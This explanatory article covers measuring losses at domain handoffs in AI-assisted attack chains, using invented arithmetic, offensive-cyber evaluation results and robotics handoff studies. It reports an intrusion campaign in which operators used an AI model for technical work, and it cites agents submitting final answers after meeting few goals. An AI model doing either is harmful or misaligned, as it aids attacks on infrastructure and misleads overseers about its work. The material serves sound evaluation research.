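# Measuring domain handoffs and integration steps in AI-assisted attack chains

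## Attack chains, domains and handoffs

An attack chain is the ordered set of stages an attacker must complete to cause a given harm. Someone who wants to damage a power station through its computers may have to raise money, buy equipment, break into the operator's network and then make the machinery misbehave. These jobs call for different people, because a fundraiser seldom knows how to break into a network, and someone who can break into an office network may never have seen a control room. A domain is a field of work with its own skills and specialists, such as finance or industrial control. A stage is a part of the chain that lies within one domain, and it may contain several steps.

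A handoff is the point where the output of a stage in one domain becomes the input of a stage in another. It usually requires integration steps, which are tasks that belong to neither stage, such as translating the output into something the next specialist can use, checking it, getting the timing right, and replanning if the output falls short.

The distinction matters for AI safety because developers and government institutes mostly test AI systems for dangerous abilities one domain at a time. A system may do well on a test of network intrusion and on a test in another domain, but neither test measures whether it can help an attacker get from one domain to the other.

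### From money to goods, from networks to machines

Weapons programmes provide an example of a handoff between finance and procurement. *The Financing of Nuclear and Other Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation* (Brewer, 2018) divides the financial side of a state programme into fundraising, disguising the funds, and procurement. Money in a domestic budget is of little use for paying a foreign supplier until it enters the international financial system. That transfer is straightforward for a state under no sanctions but, in Brewer's account, a major challenge for one under comprehensive sanctions. Two programmes with identical fundraising and procurement needs could therefore differ enormously in difficulty because of the transfer alone.

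Brewer counts disguising funds as a separate stage. That is defensible, since moving illicit money is a trade with its own specialists, but whoever defines the chain could also treat it as an integration step between raising and spending money. Either way, neither a test of fundraising nor a test of purchasing would cover it.

According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by eleven governments, North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency between January and September 2025, most of it in a single theft in February. North Korea then relied on its nationals abroad and on foreign facilitators to turn stolen assets into ordinary money for procurement and weapons programmes. But the report also describes officials using a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose value follows that of an ordinary currency,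 directly in procurement-related deals. Those deals need no conversion into ordinary money. Attackers can sometimes remove a difficult handoff from a chain in this way, and anyone measuring the chain has to allow for that.

In attacks on industrial sites, the handoff can involve knowledge instead of money. Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, split an attack on industrial control systems (the computers that run power stations, pipelines and factories) into an intrusion and a physical attack. The intrusion is much like ordinary espionage, in that the attacker gets in and gathers information about the plant. For the physical attack, the attacker must use that information to develop and test a capability suited to that particular plant. Assante and Lee warned of a possibly significant lag between the two, because development and testing take time. The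 skills needed also change, from those of a network intruder to those of someone who understands the industrial process and its safety design. Files that are useful for espionage might be too incomplete for an engineer to use in preparing the physical attack.

Two cases in their paper illustrate this divide. Havex was malware that collected information on industrial systems from thousands of sites, in a campaign of at least three years. It completed the intrusion, but as of 2015 nobody had documented a physical attack that followed from it. Stuxnet, which reportedly destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, went through both halves in a campaign that may have begun as early as 2006. The evidence doesn't show that Havex failed at the handoff. Its operators may have wanted only the information, and Assante and Lee point out that spying is often worth more to an attacker than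 destruction. Still, a test that stopped at the intrusion would give Havex and Stuxnet the same score.

A physical effect does not prove that an attacker made the handoff. Intruders can upset sensitive equipment by accident while looking around a network, and Assante and Lee group such accidents with the intrusion. They also consider it significantly easier to simply disrupt an industrial process than to manipulate it in a designed way. Whoever draws the chain therefore has to define the harm at its end quite narrowly before anyone can say whether an attempt reached that end.

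### Where the idea of a chain comes from

The attack chain is based on a military idea, the "kill chain", which American targeting doctrine divides into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) explains that it is a chain because "any one deficiency will interrupt the entire process". Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, who worked at the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin, adapted the idea to network intrusions. Their version, known as the Cyber Kill Chain, has seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives.

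Hutchins and colleagues were writing for defenders. If an intruder has to get through every phase, the defender needs to block only one, and a defender who spots the intruder in a late phase can assume that the earlier phases succeeded. The same reasoning explains why attackers find long chains hard to finish, but it applies to a single attempt. Hutchins and colleagues also noted that persistent attackers try again and adjust to what went wrong, so blocking one phase does not necessarily end a campaign.

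All seven phases of the Cyber Kill Chain lie within one domain, network intrusion, so the chain is a single stage with several steps and no handoff. Hutchins and colleagues also cited a wider chain, from a study of improvised bombs by the US National Academies, which runs from funding and recruitment through the attack to publicity afterwards. The study's committee observed that the US Department of Defense had devoted most of its effort to operations, the part that most resembles traditional military work, and recommended research aimed at disrupting the entire chain.

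MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a knowledge base of attacker behaviour drawn from real incidents. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes ATT&CK as a matrix of tactics, which are high-level goals such as gaining initial access, and techniques, which are specific methods of reaching those goals. A separate version covers industrial control systems. MITRE (2020) traces its creation to the attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016.

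ATT&CK is mainly a catalogue of attacker techniques. It gives testers useful common names for them but does not record what one technique must produce before the next can work. Assante and Lee's industrial chain comes closer to describing handoffs because it marks a boundary between domains and specifies what must cross it.

### What tests of a single domain leave out

AI developers sort their safety tests by category of risk, such as cybersecurity or biology. Within cybersecurity, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind list several common kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, the AI solves self-contained hacking puzzles. In knowledge benchmarks, it answers questions. Cyber ranges put it in a simulated network, and uplift studies measure how much it improves the work of human users. Rodriguez and colleagues found that current methods typically fail to cover all the phases of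 a cyberattack systematically, so there is a gap in testing even within a single domain.

Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar complaint. Irregular builds tests for AI developers, and it considers single-task tests very useful but insufficient, because a real operation chains many tasks together. It also offers longer tests, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body, has reached much the same view. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute criticised capture-the-flag tests for their lack of realism and limited complexity, and presented cyber ranges as a better way to test advanced systems. Ranges lengthen the chain, but the whole exercise stays within network intrusion unless the designers add industrial equipment at one end or a purchasing task at the other.

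Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that measuring what a model can do "cannot tell you about the risks". Risk assessment normally involves identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating the consequences when it does. A capability test identifies a hazard and helps estimate its frequency, but it doesn't measure whether attackers would adopt the tool or how much harm would follow if they did.

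Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of messages that trick people into giving up access or money. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023, even though language models write good phishing emails and ChatGPT had been released in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry group, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda reasoned that if losing free domain names hurt phishing that much, writing the emails was probably not what had been limiting it.

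This evidence is only suggestive. Counts of reported attacks don't show who or what wrote the messages, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools. The data also end in 2024. The reasoning is stronger than the example, since improving one part of an operation may change little if something else is limiting the operation.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda focus on adoption and impact and do not discuss handoffs directly, but their argument extends to handoffs fairly easily. Testers who measured an AI system on every stage of a chain, each time starting from a clean and correct input, would still not know what happens when a stage starts from the incomplete, late or slightly wrong output of the previous stage.

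The test that Lukošiūtė and Swanda built for their paper may help explain why this gap persists. They wrote 100 requests for help with common attack techniques, sorted by ATT&CK tactic. Several tactics, including initial access and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others), have no requests. They say this is partly because some kinds of help are easier to ask for outside a concrete attack, while others depend on the exact target. A self-contained test tends to favour work that depends little on earlier steps, and work at a handoff depends heavily on them.

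A good defence of single-domain tests is that they are cheap to run, repeatable and easier to interpret. The same 100 requests are an example. A program graded the answers, so Lukošiūtė and Swanda could run everything five times on three models and report how much the scores varied. For two of the models (both long since overtaken), the share of correct answers was a little over half, with standard errors of between one and four percentage points. Nobody can rerun a months-long operation across several domains that way. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also accept that tests of specific offensive skills are easier to relate to real operations than broad hacking competitions are. They report the counterargument to their own position that broad testing works as an early warning, since nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous. They answer that researchers have limited time and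 must set priorities, which is true, but the warning is still valuable.

When an AI system fails partway along a chain, the cause may lie in the stage where it failed or in bad material from an earlier one. Single-domain tests also help to tell these apart, because they test a stage separately. The isolated success rate of a stage is how often it succeeds when it starts from a correct, prepared input. Its chained success rate is how often it succeeds when it starts from the previous stage's actual output, counting only attempts that passed the previous stage. The handoff ratio is the chained rate divided by the isolated rate, and it equals 1 when nothing is lost at the handoff.

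### Who or what the measurement is about

A report of a success rate should also specify whether it measures an AI acting alone or a person whom an AI helps. A third quantity, uplift, is how much better the same attacker performs with the AI than without it. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* separates human uplift trials from evaluations of autonomous AI, and treats the scope of a test, from one narrow skill to a complete operation, as a separate choice. Either kind of test can therefore cover a single task or a whole chain.

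The three can differ widely. Suppose an AI acting alone completes a procurement stage in 30 attempts out of 100, people working with the AI complete it in 60, and comparable people with only the internet complete it in 55. The uplift is only 5 percentage points, but a report that gave only the 60 would sound alarming. This is why Lukošiūtė and Swanda ask for baselines that measure what attackers could do without AI and with the tools they already have. An uplift trial needs a no-AI arm, a group that does the same work without the system, for the same reason.

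Handoffs widen these differences. A person may notice that the output of one stage is unusable and repair it before going on, so an AI that makes errors at every handoff when working alone could still greatly help someone skilled at such repairs. It could also mislead a novice with a confident wrong answer that the novice can't check. The AI's score when working alone doesn't show which of these will happen.

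### A chain with four stages

The invented example below illustrates the arithmetic of chains. Its numbers do not describe any real attack or AI system. The attacker must raise funds, procure equipment, break into a network and cause a physical effect. The calculation is the same whether the attacker is an AI alone or a person using an AI.

| Stage | Domain | Isolated success rate | Attempts still going, out of 1,000 |
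|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraising | Finance | 0.80 | 800 |
| Purchasing | Procurement | 0.60 | 480 |
| Intrusion | Network intrusion | 0.60 | 288 |
| Physical effect | Industrial control | 0.75 | 216 |

The last column shows how many attempts would remain after each stage if the isolated rates held across the whole chain. Of 1,000 attempts, 800 raise the money. Of those, 60 percent complete the purchase, which leaves 480. Each later row applies its own rate to the number left in the row above.

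Each rate after the first works here as a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. For two events A and B, the definition is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

where the vertical bar reads "given". Take A as success at fundraising and B as success at purchasing. Both happen in 480 attempts out of 1,000, so P(A and B) is 0.48, and P(A) is 0.8. Dividing gives 0.6. An attempt chosen at random from the full 1,000 has a 0.48 chance of completing the purchase; an attempt that already has its money has a 0.6 chance. The lower figure already includes the failures at fundraising, so multiplying it by 0.8 would count those failures twice.

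Rearranged, the definition says that the probability of both events is P(A) × P(B | A), and the same move extends to a chain of any length. With S1 to S4 standing for success at the four stages,

P(full completion) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S2) × P(S4 | S3)

Each condition needs to name only the stage just before, because in an ordered chain an attempt that has passed one stage has passed all the earlier ones too. Strictly, the conditional terms are chained success rates. Putting the isolated rates in their place, which is sound only if each stage does as well on real inputs as on prepared ones, gives

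0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.216

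## Measuring what is lost at a handoff

Testers can check whether 0.216 is the right figure for the four-stage chain by running each stage in two ways.

First they start the stage from a correct input they have prepared. For the intrusion stage, that might be a simulated set of equipment that an expert has confirmed is right for the job. Repeating this run many times gives the isolated success rate. Then they let the attacker, either an AI alone or a person using one, go through the chain from the beginning. Whenever an attempt passes the purchasing stage, whatever the attacker bought becomes the input to the intrusion stage, mistakes included. The results of those attempts give the chained success rate.

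Everything else has to stay the same, including the attacker, the target, the time allowed and the definition of success. If the chained runs faced a harder target, a loss caused by the target would look like a loss caused by the handoff. The first stage provides a check, because no handoff comes before it. Its two success rates should agree apart from chance, and if they don't, something else differs between the runs.

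Suppose that the chained runs of the invented example give the rates below.

| Stage | Isolated rate | Chained rate | Difference | Handoff ratio | Attempts still going, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraising | 0.80 | 0.80 | none | none | 800 |
| Purchasing | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 432 |
| Intrusion | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 104 |
| Physical effect | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 62 |

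About 62 attempts in 1,000 now reach the end, instead of 216. Purchasing and intrusion succeed at the same rate when tested in isolation, so a tester who ran only prepared inputs would call them equally hard. In the chain, however, the intrusion succeeds less than half as often as the purchase.

The handoff ratios account for the whole shortfall. Write I for a stage's isolated rate, C for its chained rate and H for its handoff ratio. Since H = C / I, each chained rate is C = I × H. The first stage has no handoff before it, so C1 = I1. Then

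P(full completion) = C1 × C2 × C3 × C4 = I1 × (I2 × H2) × (I3 × H3) × (I4 × H4)

and collecting the terms gives

P(full completion) = (I1 × I2 × I3 × I4) × (H2 × H3 × H4)

With the numbers from the table, that is 0.216 × (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.216 × 0.288, or about 0.062. The split is exact even if the stages aren't independent, because each chained rate is already conditional on passing the previous stage. The first factor measures how well the attacker does the separate jobs, and the second measures how much of that success remains after the handoffs.

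### Choosing between the difference and the ratio

*Recursive Self-Improvement of Shared Executable Stacks for Zero-Shot Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts chained success from isolated success to diagnose robots that fail at sequences of tasks. In the example, this difference means that of every 100 attempts that reach the intrusion, 36 fewer succeed than would have from a prepared input. Testers can calculate the difference even when the isolated rate is zero and the ratio is therefore undefined.

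The difference can never exceed the isolated rate, so a stage that was already unreliable always seems to lose little. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 and a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 are both differences of 0.1, but the first cuts full completion by about 11 percent and the second cuts it in half. The ratios, 0.89 and 0.5, show this. The ratio is therefore better for working out what a handoff does to the whole chain, and for comparing handoffs between stages of unequal difficulty. The difference is better for counting failures at one stage, or when the isolated rate is so low that the ratio would be unstable. For example, if a stage succeeds twice in 20 prepared runs and once in 20 chained runs, the ratio is 0.5, and one more chained success would make it 1.

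Even fairly large samples leave a ratio rather uncertain. If testers run the intrusion 100 times from each kind of input and see 60 and 24 successes, the usual approximation gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.27 to 0.59 around the ratio of 0.4. Chained runs are also expensive to collect, since most attempts fail before the later stages. Testers would have to start about 230 attempts for 100 to reach the intrusion, and about 965 for 100 to reach the physical effect. They can save money by storing each successful output and starting the next stage from it several times, although ten starts from one stored purchase provide less information than ten starts from ten purchases.

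A ratio can also exceed 1 if the prepared input was worse than what the attacker really produces, or if the surviving attempts come from the more skilled attackers. The second effect is a problem in trials with people, because it raises the chained rate and can hide a real loss.

The ratios also depend on what counts as passing a stage. Suppose a stricter check at purchasing would have rejected 144 of the 432 purchases, all of which were going to fail at the intrusion anyway. Purchasing then succeeds in 288 of 800 cases and the intrusion in 104 of 288, a rate of 0.36 for each. If both isolated rates stay at 0.6, both ratios become 0.6 instead of 0.9 and 0.4. Their product is still 0.36, and full completion doesn't change. Two teams with different checks would therefore attribute the same loss to different handoffs, so a ratio means little unless the testers publish the check with it.

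### Why a handoff loses anything

A stage's output can pass its own check and still be of no use to the next stage. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls this a semantic handoff failure. One of its examples is a household robot that has to go to a can and pick it up. If the first step counts as complete once the can is in view, the robot may stop too far away to reach it. The same problem arises in network intrusion, where a test of finding flaws would record a success even if the flaw could not be used in an attack. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that finding a flaw in a piece of software does not yet show that an attack is possible, because the faulty code may not run on the target system, or the flaw may not fit into any route that achieves something.

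The way a stage succeeds can matter as much as whether it succeeds, because it can affect the next stage. *Don't Drop the BATON* (Xu, Shang and Ferrara, 2026) cites an experiment on nine robot grasping policies, the trained programs that turn what a robot sees into movements. All nine completed the first task about 95 percent of the time, but their success on the next task ranged from 0 to 78 percent. A test of the first task alone would have missed this difference.

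Context can also be lost. Irregular wrote in late 2025 that AI models failed to sustain planning, error recovery, and tracking of the network's state and their own earlier actions during long intrusions. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes long attack chains as an effective barrier for the models of that time. Part of the difficulty is that a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and important details drop out as that space fills. At a handoff between domains, the missing detail could be the reason for an earlier choice, which the first specialist had no cause to write down.

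Some errors cross the handoff because nobody notices them. Irregular cites GTG-1002, a real intrusion campaign in which human operators used an AI model for much of the technical work. The model's output sometimes included vulnerabilities that didn't exist, and the operators routinely checked it. Without those checks, each false finding would have become the starting point for the next piece of work. But checks can also cause errors. Chen and colleagues describe a robot that had already picked up the right book when its software mistook a similar book on the table for the target, treated the lift as a failure and opened the gripper.

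Finally, the next stage may begin with someone who can refuse. A supplier can turn down an order because of where the money came from, even though the fundraising stage met its own criterion for success.

### Rejected work in simulated businesses

Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*, measured this kind of rejection among AI agents doing office work. They built seven simulated business environments, including finance, logistics and manufacturing, and generated 1,050 tasks by linking small pieces of work so that later pieces use the results of earlier ones. Five language models attempted every task. In the social campaigns environment, an agent could run a supplied script successfully, submit exactly the values it produced, and still be refused because the correctly calculated result broke a rule at the receiving end. The rate of such refusals rose from 3.4 percent in the smallest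 tasks to 16.5 percent in the largest. Most of these refusals concerned requirements about historical sources or the current load on an audience.

As the finance tasks got larger, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, still met most of its local goals but stopped completing whole tasks. It met 93.7 percent of its local goals in the smallest tasks and 85.8 percent in the largest. Over the same range, the share of tasks it completed fell from 66.7 percent to zero.

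Handoffs do not account for all of this, because agents also left work undone and gave up early. Across all models and environments, the share of local goals met fell from 90.4 to 46.8 percent as the tasks grew. Liu and colleagues also looked at failed runs in which the agent had submitted a final answer. In the largest tasks, 54 percent of those agents had met less than a quarter of their goals and still had more than half of their permitted tool calls left.

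Liu and colleagues also found that, among runs that met at least 90 percent of their local goals, the share that completed the whole task fell from 95.3 percent in the smallest tasks to 71.6 percent in the largest. Part of that fall may be arithmetic, because a run can miss several goals on a long list and still meet 90 percent of them, while missing even one on a short list can put it below 90 percent. Separating this effect from loss at handoffs would have required restarting the later pieces of work from correct inputs. Liu and colleagues didn't do that, so their results give no handoff ratio.

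### Single tasks and whole scenarios in network intrusion

The best-known cyber evidence has the same limitation. Irregular's tests for AI developers include a suite called Atomic Tasks, which consists of self-contained problems, and a set of long scenarios called CyScenarioBench. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, an undated working draft, describes three nested levels of test:

- At task level, the model has to show a single skill, with nothing before or after it.
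- At path level, it works through several steps along one branch of an attack tree, which is a diagram of the routes open to an attacker and of what each step on them requires.
- At campaign level, it faces a complete simulated attack, with several possible routes, obstacles and incomplete information.

The campaign level is the most realistic but the hardest to design, and it loses its value if the scenarios leak into a model's training data. Irregular therefore takes the structure of each scenario from a real incident and builds a new environment around it, with simulated employees and defensive monitoring. Irregular records how often models fail and sorts the failures into categories such as choosing the wrong branch, planning into a dead end and losing track of context.

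Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, reported average success rates on single tasks of 80 percent in vulnerability research and exploitation, 79 percent in network attack simulation and 49 percent in evading detection. The model completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios. According to Irregular, it could perform the individual techniques but could not reliably order and adapt them over a long attack. Irregular also cautioned that the model might have done better with a different setup or different prompts.

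That explanation may well be right, but the numbers alone don't establish it. A model that succeeds at 80 percent of steps and loses nothing between them would complete a ten-step scenario about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107), so a score of zero on a small set of scenarios would not be surprising. Irregular also wrote the single tasks as separate problems for another suite, so their success rates need not match those of the scenarios' steps. Irregular's record of how the model failed is better evidence for its explanation than the contrast between 80 percent and zero.

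The zero is also out of date. OpenAI launched the next model in the series, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, and Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that it also completed no scenarios, even with up to 1,000 tool calls per run. The next OpenAI model that Irregular reported on completed some, although *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* still noted weaker performance where an attack required consistent reasoning over a long sequence. *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved all the single tasks and more scenarios than its predecessor, at a lower cost per success. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports 7 of 11 scenarios solved.

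Within a few model generations, the score on whole scenarios rose from zero to almost two thirds, so the inability to chain steps was not a lasting safeguard. Irregular had said in late 2025 that it was cautious about treating such limits as stable. The later results also show that once a model solves all the single tasks, only the longer tests can measure further progress.

CyScenarioBench covers network intrusion (including the deception of employees), so most of the steps it chains are within one domain. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, runs a 7-step simulated attack on an industrial control system alongside a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The industrial attack comes a little closer to a handoff between domains.

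### The compositionality gap

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on the failures of AI agents, describes the compositionality gap as the difference between a language model's success on sub-tasks in isolation and its success on the larger task built from them. It credits the term to Press and colleagues (2023) and reports that larger models alone do not close the gap.

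One of the benchmarks in their synthesis, TravelPlanner, tests whether a model can plan a multi-day trip that satisfies many constraints at once. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6 percent of the time, though it satisfied single constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10 percent. With separate programs to check and criticise the plans, the best reported result was about 65 percent, which suggests that better checking could close much of the gap. These results date from 2024 or earlier.

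The compositionality gap includes more than the loss at handoffs. In the four-stage example, the average isolated rate is about 0.69 and full completion is 0.062, a gap of about 0.63. But even if every handoff ratio were 1, full completion would be only 0.216. Multiplying four imperfect rates together therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap, and the handoffs account for the rest. Any chain of imperfect stages will show a gap, even if nothing is lost at the handoffs. Isolating the handoff loss requires comparing the same stage from two starting points.

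### Robots started from clean and inherited states

Robotics researchers have come closest to making that comparison. A simulator lets them save a scene and rerun the same policy from exactly that state, which is rarely possible in an office or a real network.

Rui and colleagues tested policies for household skills in BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of simulated chores. For the isolated runs, they restored the scene to the point in a recorded human demonstration where the skill began. For the chained runs, an AI agent called the same policies one after another, and each began wherever the last had stopped. Both used the same task instances, so the contents of the house could not explain a difference in results. In the isolated runs, the robot reached its target in 27 of 35 trials, picked up objects in 28 of 29, and opened doors in all 7. In 30 chained runs on ten chores, it got through an average of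 19.5 percent of the planned steps and completed almost no chores.

Some of that shortfall again comes from multiplying success rates across steps. Across all skills, the robot succeeded in 90 of 104 isolated trials, or 87 percent, and the plans averaged about 12 steps. A robot that succeeded 87 percent of the time at every step, and stopped at its first failure, would on average get through about 44 percent of such a plan with no loss at the handoffs. The actual figure is less than half of that, even though the agent could retry and replan. This calculation is rough because the mix of skills in the plans differed from the mix in the isolated trials, the samples were small, and the two kinds of run had different success criteria. An AI model judged the isolated runs and people reviewed its decisions, while one person scored progress in the chained runs from video.

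Rui and colleagues also changed one of the checks to require the robot to be within arm's reach of its target before moving on. The agent then caught 12 more cases in which the next skill could not have started, and the robot completed a chore (turning on a radio) that it had failed before. The change made no difference to most of the failures, because a better check finds bad handoffs without repairing them. More often, the policy could not reach a usable state from the awkward position it had inherited, and it ran out of time.

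A cleaner measurement of a single handoff comes from Apple's *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated humanoid robot stepped through a half-open door and then walked to a named object. Tested separately, the two tasks had success rates of 91 and 98 percent, which multiply to 89 percent, but the chain succeeded 71 percent of the time. Among the runs that got through the door, 83 percent reached the object, so the handoff ratio is 0.83 / 0.98, or about 0.85. Hu and colleagues traced the loss to the direction the robot faced when it came out of the doorway, which sometimes meant the object was no longer in view.

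The handoff doesn't explain the whole drop from 89 to 71 percent, though. Success on the first task, going through the door, fell from 91 to 85 percent in the chained runs, even though no handoff comes before it. That drop accounts for nearly a third of the total loss on a multiplicative scale. Hu and colleagues used 100 simulated environments for the single tasks and 50 for the chains, and they added a planning program to the chained runs, so either change might be responsible.

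In Chen and colleagues' Recursia system, an AI repairs a robot's shared control programs after failures. In one case, a repair raised the robot's success at turning on a stove from 0 in 10 runs to 10 in 10. The full task, which also required moving a pan, stayed at 0 in 10 because the robot then lost its grip on the pan or couldn't reach it. In another case, the robot put a mug on a plate in all 10 runs but completed the second half of the task, with a pudding, in only 1. In a failed run that the researchers examined, the mug was still in place, but the robot's software could not find the pudding. Chen and colleagues picked these few cases afterwards, with ten runs each, and did not report a success rate for the pudding task on its own. Still, the stove case shows that a stage can go from failing in every run to succeeding in every run without improving full completion.

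A chain can lose little at its handoffs. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it, as three separate skills. Over 450 chained runs, the skills had success rates of 0.956, 0.912 and 0.985, each counted only when the previous skill had succeeded. By definition, these conditional rates multiply to the share of runs that completed the chain, which was 0.858. The main finding is that each rate was within 0.03 of the same skill's rate on its own. The handoff ratios are about 0.97 for the grasp and just under 1 for the lift.

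The likely reason is that the later skills had practised on the kind of input they would receive. Nouri and colleagues collected the positions in which the first skill had ended successfully and trained the second skill from those, then did the same for the third. The standalone tests appear to have used the same collected positions. If so, a ratio near 1 is partly a product of the design, because the "prepared" inputs were themselves real outputs. The study is good evidence that practice on real outputs can nearly remove the loss, but weaker evidence of how large the loss would have been without that practice.

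### Applying the method to attack chains

The design of these experiments carries over quite well to attack chains. Testers can give an AI system, or a person using one, a correct set of purchases in one run and the purchases from an earlier attempt in another, then compare how the simulated intrusion goes. They can store real outputs, as Nouri and colleagues stored positions. They can also use the first stage to detect unintended differences between the two arms, which would have helped in Apple's study, and apply the same success criterion throughout, which Rui and colleagues did not do.

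Preparing the correct input will be harder. Rui and colleagues took theirs from recordings of people doing the chore successfully. For an attack chain, testers would need experts to produce the equivalent in simulation, and two experts might produce different correct inputs. An unusually tidy input would raise the isolated rate and make the handoff look worse than it is, so preparing several inputs would be sensible.

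The size of the loss in these experiments doesn't carry over to attacks. Even among simulated robots, it ranges from a few percent to almost everything, and it often comes from the angle of a camera or the position of an arm, which have no counterpart when an attacker buys equipment. An attacker who has bought the wrong thing may also have weeks to notice and buy again, while a robot has little time to recover, and that would push the ratio up. But suppliers, banks and defenders may be looking for a reason to refuse the attacker, and a failed attempt may alert them. None of the experiments included that kind of opponent at the handoff, or a person repairing the output along the way.

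A handoff ratio also depends on the two stages involved and how well the attacker has prepared for the handoff between them, so it isn't a fixed property of an AI model. The same grasping skill could have a ratio near 1 after one reaching skill and near 0 after another. Nouri and colleagues' result suggests that rehearsal matters a great deal, so a ratio from a group's first attempt at a chain may overstate the loss for a group that can practise it.

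## Scoring attempts that stop partway

The rate of full completion is hard to measure when few attempts finish. In the four-stage example, about 62 attempts in 1,000 reach the end. A tester who can run only ten attempts has a slightly better than even chance of seeing none finish (0.938^10 ≈ 0.53). A system that finished twice as often would still fail all ten about a quarter of the time, so a score of 0 out of 10 does not reliably distinguish the two systems.

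A pass/fail score also gives very different failures the same zero. An attacker who never raised any money scores the same as one who took over the network but couldn't make the machinery malfunction. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes the same problem within a single hacking task, where one model may find the flaw but fail to exploit it while another never finds it.

Many testers therefore use a partial-chain score, a number that gives credit for the part of the chain an attempt completed.

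### Rules for partial credit

Testers can award that credit in several ways:

- The furthest step reached is the number of the last step that the attempt completed.
- The share of steps completed is the number of completed steps divided by the number of steps in the chain.
- Milestones are checkable intermediate results, such as money in a usable account. Testers give credit for each milestone and ignore the steps in between.
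- Weighted steps work like the share of steps, except that some steps earn more credit than others.
- The share of attempts still alive at each step describes a whole set of attempts instead of a single one.

Most of these are versions of one formula. For a chain of n steps, let x1 be 1 if the attempt completed the first step and 0 if it didn't, and so on up to xn. Then

score = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + ... + wn × xn

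where the weights w1 to wn add up to 1. Setting every weight to 1/n gives the share of steps. Milestone scoring puts all the weight on a few steps, and pass/fail scoring puts all of it on the last one. In a strictly ordered chain the furthest step reached carries the same information as the share of steps, but the two come apart when an attacker can skip a step or do steps in a different order.

The share of attempts still alive contains the most information. Write S(j) for the share of attempts that completed step j of an ordered chain. S(n) is then the full completion rate, and S(j) divided by S(j − 1) is the chained success rate of step j. The average number of steps completed is also in there, because

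average steps completed = S(1) + S(2) + ... + S(n)

An attempt that stops after three steps adds to S(1), S(2) and S(3) but to no later terms, so the sum counts it once for each step it completed.

A tester who looks only at the average could easily miss a handoff that stops most attacks, as the four-stage example shows. With the handoff losses, the sum is 0.8 + 0.432 + 0.104 + 0.062 = 1.398 stages, or 35 percent of the chain. Without them, it would be 1.784 stages, or 45 percent. The handoffs reduce full completion by 71 percent but the average by only 22 percent, because a loss late in the chain affects only the last few terms of the sum.

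### Two systems and three scores

The choice of scoring rule can also decide which of two systems looks more dangerous. Suppose testers divide the four-stage chain into 12 steps. Fundraising is steps 1 and 2, purchasing is 3 and 4, intrusion is 5 to 10, and the physical effect is 11 and 12. The testers run each of two systems ten times.

| System | Last step completed in each of ten runs |
|---|---|
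| A | 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 12, 12, 12 |

System A completes 80 of 120 possible steps, and System B completes 65. If the testers instead set one milestone at the end of each stage, every run of System A passes two of the four milestones. Seven runs of System B pass two milestones and the other three pass all four, for a total of 26 out of 40.

| Scoring rule | System A | System B | Higher score |
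|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps completed | 0.67 | 0.54 | A |
| Share of milestones passed | 0.50 | 0.65 | B |
| Full completion | 0 | 0.30 | B |

System A leads on steps because the testers divided the intrusion more finely than any other part of the chain, and System A does well in the first part of the intrusion. If they merged the six intrusion steps into two (steps 5 to 7 and steps 8 to 10), the chain would have eight steps. System B would then score 0.65 and lead System A, at 0.63, even though the runs are the same.

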